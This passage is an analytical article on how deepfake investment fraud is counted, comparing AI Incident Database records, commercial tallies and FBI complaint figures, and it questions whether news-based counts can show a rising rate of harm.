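The article doesn't describe his method, but that January he and his colleagues had released a tool that uses a language model to read the news reports behind each incident and sort them by type of harm and severity. Booth (2026) noted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the researchers had not yet fully validated the tool. In their results, reports of malicious uses of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022.

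In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) at least partly checked a similar program, which uses a language model to find records that match a precise question. Mylius is a co-author, as is Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database. On two test topics, driverless cars and chatbots, the program agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. However, only three or four people rated each topic, and neither topic was fraud.

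The cybersecurity news site Cybernews did its own count of the database's 2025 records and found that 81% of the AI fraud cases used deepfakes, according to Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes*. The training company AI CERTs gives the underlying figures, which imply a total of about 132 AI fraud cases.

That 81% partly reflects which frauds people recognise as AI. A deepfake video of a Premier is visibly AI-generated, or at least arouses suspicion. If a scammer uses a chatbot to write the follow-up messages, the victim and the journalist may never know, and then nobody submits the case to an AI database.

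Two other counts use different data. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, combined the AI Incident Database with data from Resemble.AI, a voice-technology company. The academic study *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses documented frauds from around the world.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 2025 | Deepfake incidents in the database | 179 of 346, of which 107 were fraud |
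| Surfshark | First half of 2025 | Deepfake incidents in the combined data | 580, compared with 150 in all of 2024 |
| *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* | 2019 to 2025 | Frauds that used AI or deepfakes | 167 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 2025 | Deepfake investment scams affecting US residents, in the database | 21, compared with 13 in 2024 |
| Atherton | Added February to April 2026 | Synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud | 22 of 109 records |
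| Atherton | Added May to July 2026 | AI-enabled scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure | 27 of 148 records |

Surfshark found more than three times as many deepfake incidents in six months as Cybernews found in twelve. The academic study lists 167 frauds over seven years, while the Cybernews figures imply almost as many in 2025 alone. Differences that large come from the choice of sources and definitions, so none of these totals reliably estimates how much deepfake fraud there is.

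The counts agree more closely on the trend. The academic study found that cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became widely available, and that victims shifted from companies towards individuals. Its abstract presents China as evidence that regulation can reduce people's exposure to AI fraud, but a fall in documented Chinese cases could also mean that fewer became public.

All these numbers are tiny compared with the activity they are supposed to represent. The 107 deepfake frauds in the Cybernews count amount to about two a week worldwide, while the pages in Debunk.org's complaints about Meta had run an estimated 5.9 million advertisements.

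### Why news reports cannot give a rate

The database gives neither the number of people harmed nor the number exposed, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. The number of victims also varies by record. The Roger Cook record has no known victim, the fake Robert Abela record has one documented loss, and the Swedish record covers at least 5,000 people. The two Cypriot records may describe many of the same victims.

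Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to estimate the number of victims from the records. Their 21 matching records for 2025 represented between 23 and 970,166 victims. They don't explain that range, but in another example, on chatbots and self-harm, two broad records accounted for almost all of the increase. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. By default, their program uses only a record's title, short description and list of parties. An error in the description, such as the unsupported statement that each Cypriot victim lost €10,000 to €15,000, would therefore affect an estimate of losses.

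Before a scam enters the database, someone also has to notice it, recognise the AI and tell someone else. A journalist usually has to write about it, and a contributor has to submit the article. Mengesha and colleagues argue that cases drop out at every stage, and that the recorded ones tend to be dramatic, in English and about people who can make themselves heard.

The records for Cook and for President Christodoulides in December each depend on a single article. If one member of the public had not complained about the fake Cook, the advertisement could have reached just as many people without being recorded in the database.

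The totals also depend on where editors search. For the May roundup, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans, and several of the scams he added dated from 2023 and 2024. While preparing the August 2026 roundup, he noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press, which produced a cluster of records from one small country. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

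Records added late can make old fraud look like new growth. The record for Wayne Luxon, the British victim of a fake Martin Lewis, is dated 1 January 2020 but was added to the database in mid-2026. Late additions also mean that the totals for past years keep rising when records are sorted by the date of the event.

Press interest also changes, and Atherton told Booth that the growth in AI incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. He still considers news one of the best public sources, which is reasonable because no government keeps a complete register of such harms.

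Collecting more articles automatically doesn't solve the problem. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses language models to sort the news, held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460. But the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up published a week later can become a second incident. The monitor also includes stories about general trends. *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), for example, is a single entry that covers gambling fraud in Africa, $893 million of American losses and £1.28 billion of British fraud.

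Even a perfect count of victims would not show how many people saw the advertisements. Suppose a million people saw deepfake investment advertisements one year and 1,000 of them paid, and the next year three million saw them and 2,000 paid. The number of victims has doubled, but the chance that a viewer pays has fallen by a third. The rise in victims is a reason to reduce the number of advertisements, while the lower rate suggests that viewers are becoming more careful or the advertisements less persuasive.

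Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure for American victims of deepfake investment scams in 2024 and 2025. They concluded that both had probably risen, but they could not tell which had risen faster, so they labelled the trend "unclassifiable". Their best guess was that exposure had grown faster and people were learning to avoid the scams. That guess deserves little weight because it relies on security companies' figures for things like attacks on call centres, which the researchers describe as not directly relevant.

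Within months of giving The Guardian his figure, Mylius co-wrote a paper that contains no conclusion about whether the risk to each person was rising. The two positions are compatible, because fraud can dominate the news about AI even if no one knows how common it is.

### Fraud that nobody reports

The problem may be large even though the records are weak. Most victims never complain to an authority, and most complaints never become news, so the database probably misses far more frauds than it counts twice.

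Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the Federal Trade Commission which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, or about one in 21, complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover all kinds of consumer fraud, including small purchases that few people would bother to report. Somebody who has lost a house deposit may be more likely to complain.

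Some victims stay silent out of shame, and others because they don't know they are being cheated. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of the fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). They still believed the profits on their screens were real. One person was planning to sell a house to invest another $500,000 before agents talked them out of it.

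Mengesha and colleagues use the 4.8% figure to suggest that the United States may have had around 1.24 million victims of deepfake-enabled cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. They multiplied all complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud by about 20, although they admit that nobody knows how many of those cases involved a deepfake. The result is better read as a rough upper figure for all cryptocurrency investment fraud, with or without AI.

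### Cheap production from reusable parts

The term "industrial" is easiest to justify as a description of how scammers work. Mylius said in the Irish Examiner that there was "effectively no barrier to entry", and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies AI-powered scams, said the technology had become so cheap that almost anyone could use it. The low cost of voice cloning and video generation supports both claims.

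The cheap video would be of little use without the rest of the operation, and here the database's newer records add something. Atherton's August roundup has a group for scams that includes the infrastructure behind them:

- One network promoting AI-themed investments reportedly used cloaking software called Keitaro across 15,500 web domains.
- Advertisements on Reddit reportedly combined deepfake news segments with copies of media sites to promote several supposed AI investment platforms.
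- Scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds reportedly used a platform called 007TG.
- A trafficked worker in Myanmar was reportedly forced to run scams with another platform, KT.

The cautious wording comes from the database, and a record of a software platform doesn't prove that every scam run on it used a deepfake. But 15,500 domains are probably too many to be the work of a few opportunists. They also fit the other signs of shared equipment, such as the name FortuixAgent appearing in both Cyprus and Guernsey.

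Fraud on an industrial scale still relies on people. The call centre in Tbilisi needed around 85 employees to take $35.3 million, and the marketer's fee for one Swedish client would have paid for years of voice cloning. AI has made the opening advertisement much cheaper, but the advertisement was never the largest expense.

### How much money is involved

American complaints are the best measure of the losses because the FBI collects them in much the same way every year. Reported losses to investment fraud rose from $4.57 billion in 2023 to $6.57 billion in 2024 and $8.65 billion in 2025. The number of complaints rose from 39,570 to 72,984 over the same period.

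In its report for 2025, the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI separately for the first time. People filed 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Investment fraud accounted for about 4,400 of those complaints but $632 million of the losses.

| FBI figures for 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that referred to AI | AI share |
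|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime, complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| All internet crime, losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud, complaints | 72,984 | about 4,400 | about 6% |
| Investment fraud, losses | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The AI figures can be too low or too high. A victim who never realised that the video was fake had no reason to mention AI, so the FBI would have left that case out of them. But many scams offer an "AI trading platform", and a victim who complains about one may mention AI even if the scammers used a still photograph and ordinary software.

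Investment fraud was also growing for other reasons. Losses rose by about $2.1 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all of the $632 million in AI-related complaints had been new in 2025, which is very unlikely, it would account for less than a third of the increase.

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites the FBI for losses "in the billions" to fraud with synthetic media, but the FBI's first separate count of AI-related losses was under $1 billion, and it covered all uses of AI. The paper also argues that calls to families using cloned voices account for more reported incidents than the best-known corporate cases. That is consistent with the FBI's figures, in which investment fraud makes up a fifth of AI-related complaints but about 70% of the money lost.

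The February cases are little help in estimating losses. Six of the nine records on politicians, journalists and presenters have no documented loss. The largest sum, half a billion kronor in Sweden, covers pump-and-dump schemes both with and without deepfakes.

### What the deepfake itself adds

Scammers profited from fake celebrity endorsements long before they could fake videos of celebrities talking, as Ingrid Hernvall's loss to a forged news story showed. To measure what a deepfake adds, researchers would have to show two similar groups the same offer from the same celebrity, using a still picture for one group and a deepfake video for the other, and compare how many people paid.

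No published experiment does exactly that. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), by the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team and the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's financial regulator. They gave 2,010 Canadian adults a simulated $10,000 to invest through a made-up social media feed of six posts, three for legitimate investments and three for scams. Part of the participants' payment depended on how their investments performed.

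One group saw conventional scams with spelling mistakes, urgent language and guaranteed returns. Another group saw versions that the researchers had improved with cheap or free AI tools, and invested 22% more money in them than the first group did in the conventional scams. The commission concluded that AI-enhanced scams pose significantly more risk to investors.

The experiment supports that conclusion for AI in general but not for deepfakes, because the researchers improved each of the three posts in a different way. They had a language model correct the grammar in the post for a fund and make the text more persuasive. They advertised an AI-driven algorithm in the post for a trading service. Only the cryptocurrency post had an AI-generated video, in which a "respected industry expert" gave a testimonial. The 22% combines all three posts, so better writing or the appeal of AI trading might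 have produced much of the difference. The video also didn't imitate a prime minister or anyone else participants would have recognised.

Participants also had to invest all their money, and half the posts were scams, so someone choosing at random would have put about 50% into fraud. According to the OSC's summary, a simulated browser warning cut the amount invested in AI-enhanced scams by 17 percentage points, or 31%. That implies that people without the warning put about 55% of their money into the AI-enhanced scams, compared with roughly 45% for the conventional ones, so people shown the AI-enhanced posts did no better than chance. In real life, most people who see such an advertisement invest nothing, and the 22% increase among people who had to invest may not carry over to them.

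In complaints to the FBI, the average loss in investment frauds that referred to AI was about $144,000, compared with about $117,000 in the others. But deepfakes may not explain the difference, because the AI group also includes fake trading robots. The larger losses might also come from better call centres, or from victims with more savings.

Meta and Google are in the best position to answer the question. They could compare fraudulent advertisements that used stills with those that used deepfakes, looking at how often people clicked on each kind and how many later reported a loss. Neither company is known to have published such a comparison, and none has emerged from the leaked call-centre files.

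Scammers' behaviour is weaker evidence that deepfakes bring in more victims. They watch which advertisements bring in leads, and Nordea has seen them move from photographs to video, so video presumably works at least as well for them. But when a video costs almost nothing, even a very small improvement would justify the change. Deepfakes probably help, but nobody yet knows whether they bring in 2% more victims or twice as many.

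### New records after February 2026

Fake endorsements kept appearing in the database after the February analysis. In the May roundup, Atherton wrote that the pattern remained visible and that many scams adapted a common template to people a local audience already trusted. Scams were the largest group in both the May and August roundups, but fake ministers recommending investments were not the majority in either. Ten of May's 22 scam records concern health products such as joint-pain treatments and weight-loss patches. August's 27 cover scammers who used AI-generated images of missing dogs to demand money for vet bills, among others.

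Five of the August records involve current or former political leaders whose likenesses scammers used to seek investments, money or personal data.

| Record | Who the fake showed | What the scammers wanted | Date in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 | Amarsaikhan Sainbuyan, former deputy prime minister of Mongolia | Investments | 5 September 2025 |
| 1532 | Mark Carney, Prime Minister of Canada | Cryptocurrency investments | 1 July 2025 |
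| 1549 | Micheál Martin, Ireland's head of government | Investments in "Quantum AI" | 17 June 2026 |
| 1553 | Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister | High-return investments | 30 June 2025 |
| 1579 | John Mahama, President of Ghana | Money and personal data | 1 May 2026 |

Only the fakes of Martin and Mahama are dated after the February roundup. The other three are from the same period as the cases from Cyprus, Malta and Sweden, but the database recorded them later. The spread of cases from Canada to Mongolia is better evidence that scammers reuse the template in different countries than that the number of scams rose during 2026.

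One victim in the Carney case, an older woman in Ontario, lost more than $900,000. Sitharaman also appeared in a scam record in the May roundup, and fakes of Indian leaders were circulating again in October 2026.

In Singapore, scammers took US$3.8 million using a fake of the country's prime minister on a Zoom call. The scam resembles the 2024 fraud against the engineering company Arup, in which an employee approved a $25 million transfer after a video call where every other participant was fake. Calls like these can produce much larger losses than most of the advertisements, but the scammers have to choose a target and prepare for that person. These calls are therefore poor evidence of mass production, even though the same technology makes both possible.
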